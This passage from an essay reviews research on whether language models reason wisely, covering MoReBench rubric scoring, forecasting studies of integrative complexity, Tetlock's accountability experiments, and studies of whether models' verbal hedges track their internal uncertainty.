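The most direct test would be to give models the interview problems that psychologists give to people and score the answers on the same criteria. Igor Grossmann's team tried this on a small scale in 2024 for a BBC feature by the science writer David Robson. Robson reports in *Dear AI* that Grossmann wrote prompts based on the "Dear Abby" letters and gave them to GPT-4 and Claude Opus, and three research assistants scored the answers.

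In one letter, a newly married woman describes arguments with her husband, who insists that they go to bed at the same time. GPT-4 described how the conflict might end well or badly. It told the couple to agree on a bedtime that suited them both, or to agree that different bedtimes were fine. The answer scored two out of three each for recognizing change, seeking compromise and predicting a resolution, but zero for both intellectual humility and considering different perspectives.

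Robson reports that this pattern was fairly typical of both models. Grossmann's impression was that they did better than people on a range of dimensions, but not on humility. But he called the analysis "quick and dirty", and it included no group of people answering exactly the same prompts. His team doesn't seem to have published a paper on the scores.

The pattern still counts slightly against the view that models simply copy the markers. "I might be wrong" is the easiest marker to copy, yet GPT-4 left it out while suggesting two workable compromises.

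In one study, newer language models rated themselves as more intellectually humble than human experts rated themselves. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 35 physicians and psychologists. Both groups read fictional cases of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia, and decided who needed long-term care from another person. On a self-report measure of intellectual humility, the models averaged 41.4 and the experts 29.0. If every model were paired with every expert, the model would have the higher score in about 98% of the pairs.

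These humility scores were unrelated to how consistently the models decided, although seven models are too few to rule out a modest relationship. A defender of models can fairly point out that consistency was poor among the experts too. Ratings of how well a person functioned did not significantly predict who got support in either group.

No full study of models' scores on coded wise-reasoning tasks seems to exist. Johnson and colleagues only propose one, and in April 2026 the University of Waterloo still described their benchmarks as suggestions. In *The Wisdom Turing Test* (2025), an On Wisdom podcast episode co-hosted by Grossmann, listeners heard several people and one AI answer questions about living wisely, then voted on who was wisest and which was the AI. This poll was informal, so the better evidence comes from related tasks.

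### Advice, ratings and multiple choice

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal, Tandon and Gray, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the Ethicist column in the *New York Times*. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, 900 evaluators recruited online rated the model's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct". An earlier study by a team that included Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School found no significant difference between Appiah's advice and GPT-4's, as judged by ethics experts, students and online raters. GPT-4 had been trained on many of Appiah's columns, but not on the dilemmas in that study.

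The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that casual raters are a better guide than Appiah. He says someone who reads quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah reached through long and earnest thought. His objection has less force against the ethics experts. Terwiesch objects that a persuasive writer can persuade readers that the advice is good, and this applies to the experts too.

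Writing style can't affect the score on a multiple-choice test. PsyPost's *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds* describes one with 12 social scenarios, each with four possible courses of action. Five chatbots and 276 applicants for pilot training picked the best and worst action in each, and the researchers scored the choices against the judgments of 109 experts. The chatbots did better than the applicants. But the test rewards agreement with expert opinion, so it provides little evidence about how well chatbots judge cases on which experts disagree.

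Language models do less well when they give numerical ratings. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* summarizes a study in which ChatGPT's moral ratings of 60 situations correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52. One version of the model used only nine different scores, while the human ratings took 57 different values. That version may have missed differences that people saw, or it may just have used the scale coarsely. Studying its written reasons could help show which explanation is right.

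### How MoReBench scores an answer

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas designed to assess written reasoning of this kind in language models. In some, a user wants advice, for instance about whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In others, an AI agent has to decide for itself, for instance whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

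Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, wrote a rubric of at least 20 weighted yes-or-no criteria for each case. A second expert reviewed each rubric. The weights run from +3 for a critically important feature to −3 for a critically harmful one. About 39% of the 23,018 criteria concern whether the answer identifies the relevant considerations, and 24% concern how it integrates them. The rest cover clarity, practical help and the avoidance of harmful advice.

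Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, judges whether an answer meets each criterion. An answer satisfies a positive criterion by meeting it and a negative one by avoiding what it describes. On the 0-to-100 scale that Chiu and colleagues describe, the score is the share of the total weight that the answer satisfies:

$$s = 100 \times \frac{\sum_j |w_j|\,c_j}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 otherwise.

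An invented rubric for the friend's meal shows how this works:

| Criterion | Weight | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes that the friend cooked to show affection | +3 | Yes |
| Considers whether the food could make the user ill | +2 | Yes |
| Explains whether kindness outweighs honesty here, and why | +3 | No |
| Tells the user to mock the meal | −2 | Yes (the answer avoids it) |

The total weight is 10 and the answer satisfies 7, so it scores 70. It has noticed the main considerations without weighing them.

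Chiu and colleagues mainly scored thinking traces, the intermediate text that reasoning models write before their final answers. On average, the traces satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 48% of those about integrating considerations. Scores were almost unrelated to the models' results in mathematics, coding or general reasoning. The researchers concluded that even the leading models of the time were weak at moral reasoning.

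Some of this weakness may come from judging models by their traces. For most closed models, outsiders can see only a generated summary of the trace, which may leave out some of the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces satisfied 27% of the integration criteria, the lowest share of any model. But when Zhu and Lazar rescored final answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among 13 models, with 75 points. In several model families the smallest model had the best trace score, and Chiu and colleagues suggest that larger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If so, a low trace score could underrate a model's reasoning, as coders would underrate the blunt aunt's.

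Zhu and Lazar note that without a human comparison, nobody can say whether 60% agreement with a rubric is worse than human performance. Chiu and colleagues provide a rough comparison. They had experts write essays of about 500 words on 30 of the cases. Two groups argued for opposite conclusions, and their best essays averaged 0.53 and 0.55. The small difference suggests that the rubrics don't favor one side.

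These figures are harder to compare with the models' scores because 0.53 can be read in two ways. If it means 53 out of 100, the models' final answers, at 63 to 75, scored higher than the experts' essays. But the paper's formula gives scores from −1 to 1, and on that scale 0.53 is about 77 out of 100, slightly above the best model. The stronger models are not far behind the experts on either reading, although a model that writes more than 500 words has more chances to satisfy criteria.

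### Giving models the philosophers' task

The philosophers' rubrics listed what a good answer should contain, but the models had to write an answer, and a single essay shouldn't mention everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave the models the philosophers' task, asking each to write a rubric for each of 100 cases. The same judge model then checked whether the point behind each human criterion appeared anywhere in the AI-written rubric.

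| Model | Score of its open answers | Human considerations in its list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

Zhu and Lazar treat the first three as frontier models and the other four as small ones. The frontier models' open answers earned 68 to 72 points, but their lists contained 84 to 89% of the human considerations. The frontier models could therefore produce, on request, many of the considerations missing from their answers.

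The models also listed points that the philosophers had left out. Across 11 models and 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 criteria that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the human one. The result is more impressive because they had chosen cases where the human rubrics seemed likely to contain the largest number of unique points.

The content of the models' extra criteria is less impressive. About 59% of their unique criteria concerned practical wisdom and framing or epistemic humility, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way or separating facts from assumptions, compared with a third of the philosophers'. Another 15% of the models' unique criteria concerned consequences, harms or benefits, compared with 36% of the philosophers'. Advice to present a dilemma in a balanced way fits almost any case and resembles the markers that psychologists count.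 Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some would not count advice about how to reason as a substantive moral consideration.

### Rewriting the rubrics

Zhu and Lazar also argue that the human rubrics were harder to satisfy than they should have been. They found 5,181 pairs in which a human criterion and a model's criterion made the same or nearly the same point about a case, and checked the same answer against both. The answers met the model's version 89.4% of the time and the human version 81.4%. The human versions often combined several demands or required the answer to explain a point as well as mention it.

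Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include and shouldn't depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public cases against this rule and proposed changes, which Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted or replaced. Together they rewrote 5,043 criteria, or 44%. In an invented example about the friend's meal, "considers whether to be honest with the friend" would replace "warns that white lies about food will erode the friendship", which a thoughtful answer might well omit.

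With the new rubrics, the average score of 13 models rose 18.4 points, from 70.9 to 89.3. The two models that rewrote the rubrics were among the 13, but there is no obvious sign that this gave them an advantage. GPT-5.4 gained 19.6 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 17.3, both close to the average gain.

Loosening any test's criteria would raise scores, so the gain alone doesn't show that the models reason well. It does show that much of the shortfall depended on how the experts had worded their criteria. Zhu and Lazar are persuasive on this narrower point, and the original score of 70 doesn't prove poor moral reasoning.

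The new rubrics create a different problem, because Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scores 89.0 on them, nearly the same as GPT-5.4 and almost five points above Claude Sonnet 4. Either very small models are about as good at moral reasoning as much larger ones, or the revised test no longer measures much of the difference between them. Making a criterion more general can remove an unfair demand, but a model may then no longer have to notice what is particular about the case, which Aristotle thought was the hard part of practical wisdom.

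### Listing and weighing

The small models' results in the table weaken the optimistic reading. On average, their lists captured only about 3 percentage points less of the human rubrics than the frontier models' lists did, and LLaMA 3.1 8B's lists captured more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But the small models' open answers scored about 15 points lower than the frontier models'. A model's ability to list the right considerations is therefore weak evidence that it can use them.

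Coders of wise reasoning reward lists of viewpoints and possible outcomes. If a model with 3 billion parameters can produce 81% of the considerations that philosophers thought important, producing many of them doesn't show much about judgment, so this result fits the skeptic's view as well as the optimist's.

According to Zhu and Lazar, writing a rubric demonstrates a model's knowledge, while an open answer tests whether the model can organize that knowledge into a valid and reasonable argument. They think the difference depends heavily on post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model responds. Qwen 3.5 9B fits this explanation. It is also small, but newer than the four small models in the table, and its open answers scored 72.4 on the original rubrics across the full set of public cases, compared with 70.2 for GPT-5.4.

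Open answers are still an imperfect test of weighing, because a higher score could come from better weighing or from mentioning more considerations. In the invented rubric above, an answer scored 70 without explaining whether kindness or honesty should take priority. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method can't establish whether a recommendation follows from the argument before it, and they leave open whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

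The evidence is strongest for the first two of the four abilities, recognizing morally relevant facts and turning them into considerations. Models can do both in cases with a lot of specific detail, which goes beyond the stock phrases in the empty answer about the wallet. It is much less certain that they can decide which consideration should prevail.

### What would "genuine" add?

Suppose a model did well on all four abilities in every case anyone gave it. It would change its advice when Willa mentioned that her son was exploiting his sister, but not when he merely complained more loudly. It would do the same in hospital cases and rent disputes, whatever the wording or format. According to the functional argument, denying that its judgment was genuine would then add nothing useful.

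The argument begins with how people judge each other. They call a friend wise, without examining her brain, because her advice responds to the facts and has been good in many situations. They distrust an imitator because they expect him to go wrong when the case changes. If he never does, they can no longer predict anything about his advice by calling him an imitator.

In *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, Piran (2026) proposes a test based on this view. He defines artificial wisdom by behavior alone. A system should revise its judgment when relevant facts change and keep it under irrelevant pressure. Words of caution and lists of stakeholders count only if they affect the decision.

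One of his examples has six stages. A research team wants to publish a data file that contains records about individual participants. The system should withhold the file and propose releasing totals instead. Once the team has checked the totals, the system should permit their release. A sponsor then demands the original file, and the system should not change its decision. Next, an audit finds that someone could reconstruct individual records from the totals, so the system should pause the release. It should keep the pause when someone repeats the request more confidently, and lift it after a review confirms that corrected totals are safe.

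A system that refuses every release would sound prudent throughout, and it would be right at three of the six stages (at the start, after the audit and when someone repeats the request). But it would respond correctly to only one of the three relevant changes. It would get full marks for stability, because it stayed correct the one time it faced irrelevant pressure after a correct answer. Piran takes the lower of the two rates, so the system's combined score would be one-third. A system that always released the original file would earn no credit for consistency, since persisting in a mistake doesn't count as stability.

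This is the test that separated the mother's two friends, applied to more changes of fact. It's a clear improvement on counting markers, but Piran has yet to validate it. He plans to use 256 scenarios and 12 model families, and calls it an open question whether the results will predict good decisions better than general capability does.

The best answer to the functional argument is that nobody can test every relevant variation. If a model passes 300 randomly chosen cases without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 1% of similar cases. It could still fail more often on cases of a different kind, and people need wisdom most in situations unlike any they have met before.

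How the model produced its earlier answers matters for those cases. One model might have learned to notice when somebody is taking advantage of a relative, while another might have learned how stories about greedy brothers usually end. They could agree on all 300 cases but disagree when the exploitation is subtle and the brother is charming. The claim that only the first has genuine judgment is then a prediction about untested cases, and evidence about how each model works could support or undermine it. Johnson and colleagues warn about systems that match a wise person's decisions without the metacognition. They say such a system would "often" succeed, which allows for this kind of failure.

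A defender of the functional view can accept all of this, because that view defines genuine judgment by how a system would behave in untested cases. The disagreement is deeper if the system would also behave perfectly in those cases. A machine with a stored reply to every possible conversation would pass any test, but it would only look up answers, without weighing considerations against each other. Most people would probably deny that it has judgment, which suggests that they care about the process as well as the results.

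But no real machine could hold such a table, which helps the case for language models. A model has limited storage, so if it handles a very large number of new cases well, it must be using something more general than stored replies. That could be an understanding of what matters in each case, or a set of shortcuts that works on most of the cases people have tried.

Current models are also some way from meeting the argument's condition. Zhu and Lazar concede that a model can write good rubrics and still fail in messier settings, where it has to work out for itself what matters. They also cite research in which incidental emotional details shifted models' moral judgments, even in fairly clear cases.

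## Whether the markers go with good judgment in people

Scoring machines by the markers of wise reasoning makes little sense if the markers don't go with good judgment in people. To test whether they do, researchers need problems on which they can later tell who judged well. Forecasting tournaments provide such problems, while family quarrels rarely do. Forecasters estimate the probability of events such as a missile launch or a change of government and write down their reasons. The organizers then check the estimates against what happened.

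For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political experts over many years. Experts who drew on many ideas, whom he called foxes, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explained events by one big idea. But he sorted the experts mainly by a questionnaire about how they think, so his result links better forecasting to a style of thinking and doesn't show which features of a text to look for.

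### What accurate forecasters write

In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (2022), Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, including Tetlock, looked for such features in the reasons that forecasters gave. A central measure was integrative complexity, which scores a text from 1 to 7 for distinguishing and connecting viewpoints. A text gets a 1 if it allows only one right view and a 3 if it develops at least two. Higher scores require connecting the viewpoints, for instance by explaining a trade-off between them.

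One question in 2019 was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer. One forecaster answered that North Korea was not afraid to test missiles and would probably do so again, if only to annoy its opponents. This answer scored 1.5. In a more complex answer, a forecaster described a cycle of provocation and aid, and suggested that North Korea might return to testing because the American president was distracted. The forecaster then weighed this against the risk of trouble with China and concluded that a launch was possible but not very likely.

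Human scorers treat phrases such as "on the other hand" only as hints. As Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock explain in *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (2003), such a phrase is neither necessary nor sufficient for a particular score. Karvetski and colleagues had tens of thousands of texts, so they used AutoIC, a program that relies on words and phrases experts have linked to complexity. It also separates dialectical complexity, which comes from weighing competing views ("however"), from elaborative complexity, which comes from adding reasons for a single view ("moreover").

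The researchers first studied 485 online workers in a 2019 tournament. They then turned to the Good Judgment Project, which ran from 2010 to 2015 and included "superforecasters", the top performers of earlier years. They averaged each person's text features over many forecasts and correlated the averages with accuracy:

| Feature of the text | 2019 tournament | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
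| Comparison with similar past cases | .18 | .32 |
| Dialectical complexity | .20 | .28 |
| Integrative complexity overall | .17 | .28 |
| Tentative words ("maybe", "perhaps") | .17 | .03 |

These correlations are modest. Suppose we pick two forecasters at random and guess that the one who writes with more dialectical complexity is more accurate. With a correlation of .28 and normally distributed scores, we would be right about 59% of the time. Length explains part of the link, because accurate forecasters wrote somewhat more, and longer texts scored much higher on complexity. But the first three features predicted accuracy significantly better than length did.

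Of the four features, tentative words are the closest to the marker for intellectual humility, and they were the least reliable predictor of accuracy. They were associated with accuracy in the first sample but not in the second. Training in forecasting made people more accurate and their language less tentative. The features that predicted accuracy in both samples usually take more work. Anyone can add "perhaps", but a forecaster who mentions that North Korea last launched such a missile in 2017 has to know it or look it up.

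Another result supports judging people by the reasoning they display rather than by their own reports of how they reasoned. In the project's last year, forecasters ticked a box if they had considered similar past cases. These self-reports correlated .15 with accuracy, compared with .33 for a computer model's detection of such comparisons in the forecasters' texts.

Hedges can be informative when writers choose them carefully. Mandel and Barnes (2018), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, took 2,013 forecasts that intelligence analysts had expressed in words such as "likely" and translated them into numerical probabilities. These matched the outcomes very well, although the analysts were underconfident. An analyst who writes "very likely" instead of "likely" commits to a higher probability, which would look wrong if the predicted events repeatedly failed to happen,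 while a loose "perhaps" is compatible with almost any outcome.

### Wise reasoning and cooperation

Accurate forecasts are only part of good judgment, and researchers also expect wise reasoning to help people balance their own interests against other people's. In *Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation*, Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel (2017) tested this with an economic game. Four strangers each receive 40 cents and decide how much to put into a shared pot, which the researchers double and divide equally. If all four give everything, each ends up with 80 cents, but a player who keeps everything while the other three give everything ends up with a dollar.

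Earlier studies had found that people who deliberate before deciding often give less. In the first experiment, 634 people recalled a difficult experience with a friend and rated how wisely they had reasoned about it, for example by looking for a compromise. They then played the game. Some had to decide within ten seconds, some had to wait at least ten seconds, and the rest could take as long as they liked.

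Waiting seemed to reduce contributions among people who reported little wise reasoning and increase them among people who reported a lot. Neither effect was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. When deciding spontaneously, people who reported a lot of wise reasoning were no more generous than anyone else.

In two further experiments, the researchers encouraged some participants to view the decision as an outsider would, in one case by telling them to use third-person language while deciding. People who took longer to decide gave less if they thought in the first person, but not if they thought in the third. The wisdom-related effects in all three experiments were small to moderate, roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations.

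These experiments support the markers less strongly than the forecasting results do. In the first experiment, participants rated their own wise reasoning, which has the usual problems of self-report. In the other two, the researchers analyzed what people wrote about the game, for example by looking for moral terms, but didn't score it for wise reasoning. In the third experiment, telling people to wait had no significant direct effect on contributions, so the finding depends partly on how long people chose to take. Giving to a shared pot is generous, but a person who keeps 40 cents in a single game with anonymous strangers hasn't necessarily judged badly.

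### Audiences and occasions

People also sound more or less complex depending on whom they are addressing. According to Scientific American's *Your Favorite Candidate Speaks Simplistically. That's OK. For Now*, Tetlock scored speeches and statements by American presidents from William McKinley to Gerald Ford in a 1981 study and found that all of them except Herbert Hoover spoke more complexly after the election than during the campaign.

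Incumbents who ran for re-election went back to simpler speech, which suggests that presidents' more complex speech after taking office is impression management, or choosing what to say for its effect on an audience. If it came from learning how complicated the job is, it would probably have lasted, since they are unlikely to have forgotten what they learned. The pattern may also be changing. NBC New York reports that the psychologist Lucian Gideon Conway, who created AutoIC, found that Republican presidents' speech increasingly becomes less complex after they take office.

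Suedfeld and colleagues point out that a grueling campaign could also reduce complexity through stress. To separate the explanations, researchers can compare what leaders say in public with what they say in private, where they have less reason to perform. Two studies found the difference that impression management predicts and three didn't. PsyPost describes a later study which found that Saddam Hussein spoke with mostly the same complexity in both settings, though with more in private when he spoke about the United States. Even private letters may not settle the question, because a famous person may write them with future readers in mind.

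Stress can greatly change a person's score. The Confederate general Robert E. Lee averaged 4.60 at the battle of Antietam and 1.50 at Spotsylvania, when his army was much weaker, and his score recovered as soon as he decided to surrender. Psychologists who had only the Spotsylvania texts would have thought him a very simple thinker.

In *The Wisdom in Virtue* (2017), 623 participants endorsed strategies such as intellectual humility more strongly for other people's conflicts than for their own, except for those who cared most about pursuing virtue, who endorsed them about equally for both. This fits Glück's view that good answers about strangers' problems don't guarantee wisdom in one's own life.

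It is hard to tell from leaders' statements in a crisis whether complex thinking helps prevent war, because the occasion also affects what they say. Their statements became simpler in the run-up to the First World War and the Korean War, but stayed as complex or became more so in the Cuban Missile Crisis and other crises that ended without war. Complex thinking may have helped leaders find a compromise. But the decision to fight may have come first, since leaders who have already made it have little reason to discuss the other side's legitimate concerns.

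### When complex thinking makes judgment worse

Suedfeld and colleagues argue that complexity is unrelated to whether a decision is moral or correct. In the 1930s, Neville Chamberlain tried to balance deterrence of Nazi Germany with reassurance, while Winston Churchill called Germany a gangster state that understood only force. Chamberlain's policy was more complex, but most experts now think Churchill was right. In the 1850s, moderates who wanted to end slavery and also preserve the Union reasoned in more complex ways than the abolitionists, but most people now admire the abolitionists more. These examples show that a simple view can be the better one, though hindsight makes them easy to find.

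Tetlock's experiments on accountability provide more systematic evidence. In *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), he says that accountability makes people more self-critical only when they respect the audience, don't know its views, and feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done. Otherwise, they often adopt the audience's opinion or hold more stubbornly to their own. For example, *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which advertising professionals who had to answer to others could emphasize socially acceptable information over the most accurate.

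Extra thought can improve judgment under the right conditions. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) summarizes a study in which people predicted how others had answered a personality test. Those who expected to justify their predictions were more accurate and had more realistic confidence, and more complex thinking accounted for part of the improvement.

Tetlock and Boettger's own experiment shows how the same habit can backfire. They asked 160 undergraduates at Berkeley, where the grade average was about 3.0, to predict the grades of a student named Robert. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied, either 3 or 31. Others also learned facts that earlier raters had judged useless for predicting grades, such as that he was cheerful and played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. Half the participants expected to explain their impressions in a recorded interview, and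 the other half knew their answers would stay confidential.

| Participants | Distance from 3.0, study hours only | Distance from 3.0, with useless facts | Complexity of thoughts, with useless facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential | 0.58 | 0.32 | 1.50 |
| Expecting an interview | 0.62 | 0.11 | 2.10 |

The useless facts pulled both groups' judgments toward the average, an error that psychologists call the dilution effect. Participants who expected an interview thought in more complex ways and made the larger error. The useless facts reduced the influence of study hours by 82% among these participants and by 45% among the others.

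Their written thoughts help explain why. One participant read that Robert had never dated anyone for longer than two months, took this as a sign of emotional instability, and concluded that his grades would suffer. Another decided that a cheerful student must be superficial.

When participants received further relevant facts, those who expected an interview made more extreme predictions than the others, so caution alone can't explain the result. They used more information of every kind but were no better at telling which of it mattered. Professionals may respond differently. *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006) reports that earlier studies of auditors found a dilution effect that accountability didn't enlarge.

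The experiment gives reason to be wary of any scoring method that credits each additional consideration. A friend advising Willa about her children could mention the son's hobbies, the daughter's job and house prices, but give too little weight to the fact that the son is exploiting his sister.

### Sounding wise on purpose

The most direct test of imitation would be to tell some people to sound as wise as possible, let others answer normally, and compare the two groups' scores and the quality of their decisions. *The Strategic Manipulation of Linguistic Complexity* (Repke, Conway and Houck, 2018) addresses a closely related question in three studies of deceptive communications. It notes that studies separating real thinking from self-presentation are hard to design and that the evidence "is not abundant". Its results support the view that liars make their language more or less complex according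 to what they hope to gain, rather than the view that lying is tiring and therefore makes language simpler.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Two ways to be complex and why they matter*, Conway, Thoemmes and colleagues (2008) found that people who argued falsely for a view they rejected showed more elaborative complexity but less dialectical complexity. Dialectical complexity is the better predictor of forecasting accuracy. But the finding may not apply to people who are trying to look balanced, because they have good reason to mention the other side, while people pretending to hold an opinion have more reason to pile up arguments for it.

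Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, gave forecasters the same training and randomly assigned them to different scoring rules. One group was scored only on accuracy. Another was scored on good reasoning instead, with half the score coming from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasons and half from activities such as updating forecasts and including links.

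The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score:

$$B = \sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability a forecaster gives to outcome $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if that outcome happens and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who gives 75% to an event that happens, and so 25% to its not happening, scores 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0.

When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the group scored on accuracy had a Brier score of 0.28 and the group scored on reasoning had 0.33, a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. In Karvetski and colleagues' data, forecasters scored on their reasoning also wrote about 35% more words than trained forecasters who weren't scored this way.

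The people scored on their reasoning weren't faking it. Chang and colleagues found that this scoring led them to share knowledge more effectively, which made their readers more accurate. But the experiment shows that rewarding people for explaining themselves well can produce longer explanations and less accurate forecasts than rewarding them for being right.

### From people to language models

A modest correlation in people may not hold for a system trained on the texts they wrote. People who consider a problem carefully tend to mention other views and also tend to judge better, so careful thinking can connect the marker with the judgment. If it is the only connection, the correlation between marker and judgment is the product of two others:

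$$r_{\text{marker, judgment}} = r_{\text{thinking, marker}} \times r_{\text{thinking, judgment}}$$

Suppose that in people, careful thinking correlates .6 with the marker and .5 with good judgment. The marker then correlates .30 with good judgment, close to the higher figures for forecasters. Now suppose the first correlation is only .1 in a language model, because the model has learned to use the marker whether or not it has worked through the problem. The marker's correlation with good judgment falls to .05, and using it to pick the better of two answers would work about 52% of the time, compared with 60% in people. These numbers are invented, but they show that the correlation found in people could nearly disappear in a model even if careful thinking were just as useful to it.

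The first correlation could fall because a model can produce the phrases more easily than a person can. People usually need time and attention to find an opposing view or a similar past case, and many don't bother. In the last year of the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters wrote 83 words per forecast on average, while untrained people working alone wrote 28. A language model can write 83 words as easily as 28, and it needs no more computation to produce "perhaps" than "certainly".

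A model may also use a marker too consistently for it to be informative. The marker is informative among people because some use it more than others. If developers have trained a model to mention several viewpoints in every answer, readers can't use that marker to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

Some of the link between the markers and good judgment in people could still carry over to language models. Writers who raise an objection often go on to answer it, so a model trained on their texts may have learned to answer objections as well as raise them. Writing the objection down might also affect what the model concludes, much as third-person language seemed to affect people in the cooperation game. Researchers can't tell from the human data whether this happens, so they would have to measure how well the markers predict the quality of a model's answers.

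Such a test should probably treat the markers separately. A reader can look up a past case that a model cites to see whether it is real and whether it resembles the present one. Checking a hedge such as "perhaps" requires comparing many such hedges with how often the model turns out to be right.

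## Whether a model's hedges track what it knows

Researchers can check expressed uncertainty more exactly than any other marker of wise reasoning, because factual questions have answers. Suppose a model answers 100 trivia questions, gives each answer a stated confidence of 60%, and gets 60 right. It is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence equals the share of its answers that are right, but that confidence doesn't help a user tell which 40 answers are wrong.

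Another model also gets 60 right, but it says "90% sure" on half the questions and "30% sure" on the other half. It is right on 45 of the 50 questions marked 90% and 15 of the 50 marked 30%, so it is perfectly calibrated too. It has good discrimination, meaning its confidence tends to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A user can rely on the 90% answers and look up the rest.

The Brier score, also used in the forecasting studies, reflects both qualities. It is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The forecasters' version also counted the alternative outcome, which doubles the score. The model that always says 60% scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The other model scores 0.09 on its confident half and 0.21 on the rest, which averages to 0.15.

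*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) treats calibration and discrimination as separate parts of metacognition, which researchers can measure independently. To measure calibration error, they group answers by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. To measure discrimination, they often use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

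| What the model says | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "60%" every time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| "90%" on half, "30%" on half | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| "100%" on half, "80%" on half | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

The model in the last row gives the same answers as the one above it but exaggerates its confidence, and its Brier score is the worst of the three. Yet a user who learned that the answers it rates "80%" are right 30% of the time could recover all the information in its ratings. A badly overconfident model's ratings can therefore still carry useful information about its errors.

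### Comparing hedges with repeated answers

Models often express uncertainty in words instead of percentages. Researchers can compare those words with the model's accuracy or with its own uncertainty, and they call a good match with its own uncertainty faithful calibration. For example, a model that learned a wrong date from its training data and would repeat it every time is faithful when it states the date without hedging.

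To estimate this internal uncertainty, researchers usually ask the model the same question many times. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, sampled 20 extra answers to each question and counted how many contradicted the original:

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{\text{contradicting answers}}{\text{sampled answers}}$$

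If a model's answer dates a town hall to 1887 and 8 of the 20 extra answers give another year, the model's confidence in 1887 is 0.6. A second model then estimates, from the wording alone, how likely a reader would think the answer is to be true. A flat "1887" might get 1.0 and "probably 1887" might get 0.7. The faithfulness of an answer is 1 minus the gap between this estimate and the model's confidence, so the flat answer scores 0.6 and the hedged one 0.9.

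Yona and colleagues averaged these scores so that every level of internal confidence counted equally. On this scale, a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. Five GPT and Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 without special instructions, because they never hedged, even when their repeated answers varied a lot. Telling them to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, but hedging was still only weakly related to confidence. The models hedged on some answers they gave consistently and didn't hedge on some that kept changing.

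Those models are now old, but *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a larger study a year later, had similar results. It tested 16 models on 10 datasets, including trivia, mathematics and science. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without special instructions, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple requests to express uncertainty. Across datasets, only 2 of the 16 models showed a significant correlation between how decisive they sounded on average and how confident they were.

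Liu and colleagues had more success with what they call metacognitive prompts, which tell a model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and give it examples of hedging phrases. These prompts raised average faithfulness by up to 0.24 over a simple request, and human raters preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time. Much of the improvement came from the example phrases. On one trivia dataset, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 with the simple request, about 0.69 with the examples alone, and 0.75 with the full prompt.

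The improvement may be less impressive than it looks, because a model could also score 0.75 by sounding half-sure about everything. If its internal confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average distance from 0.5 would be 0.25. As with the model that always answers "60%", users couldn't tell from its hedges which answers to trust. The faithfulness score alone doesn't show whether the prompts made models hedge in the right places or just hedge more.

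### Do models have their own meaning for "perhaps"?

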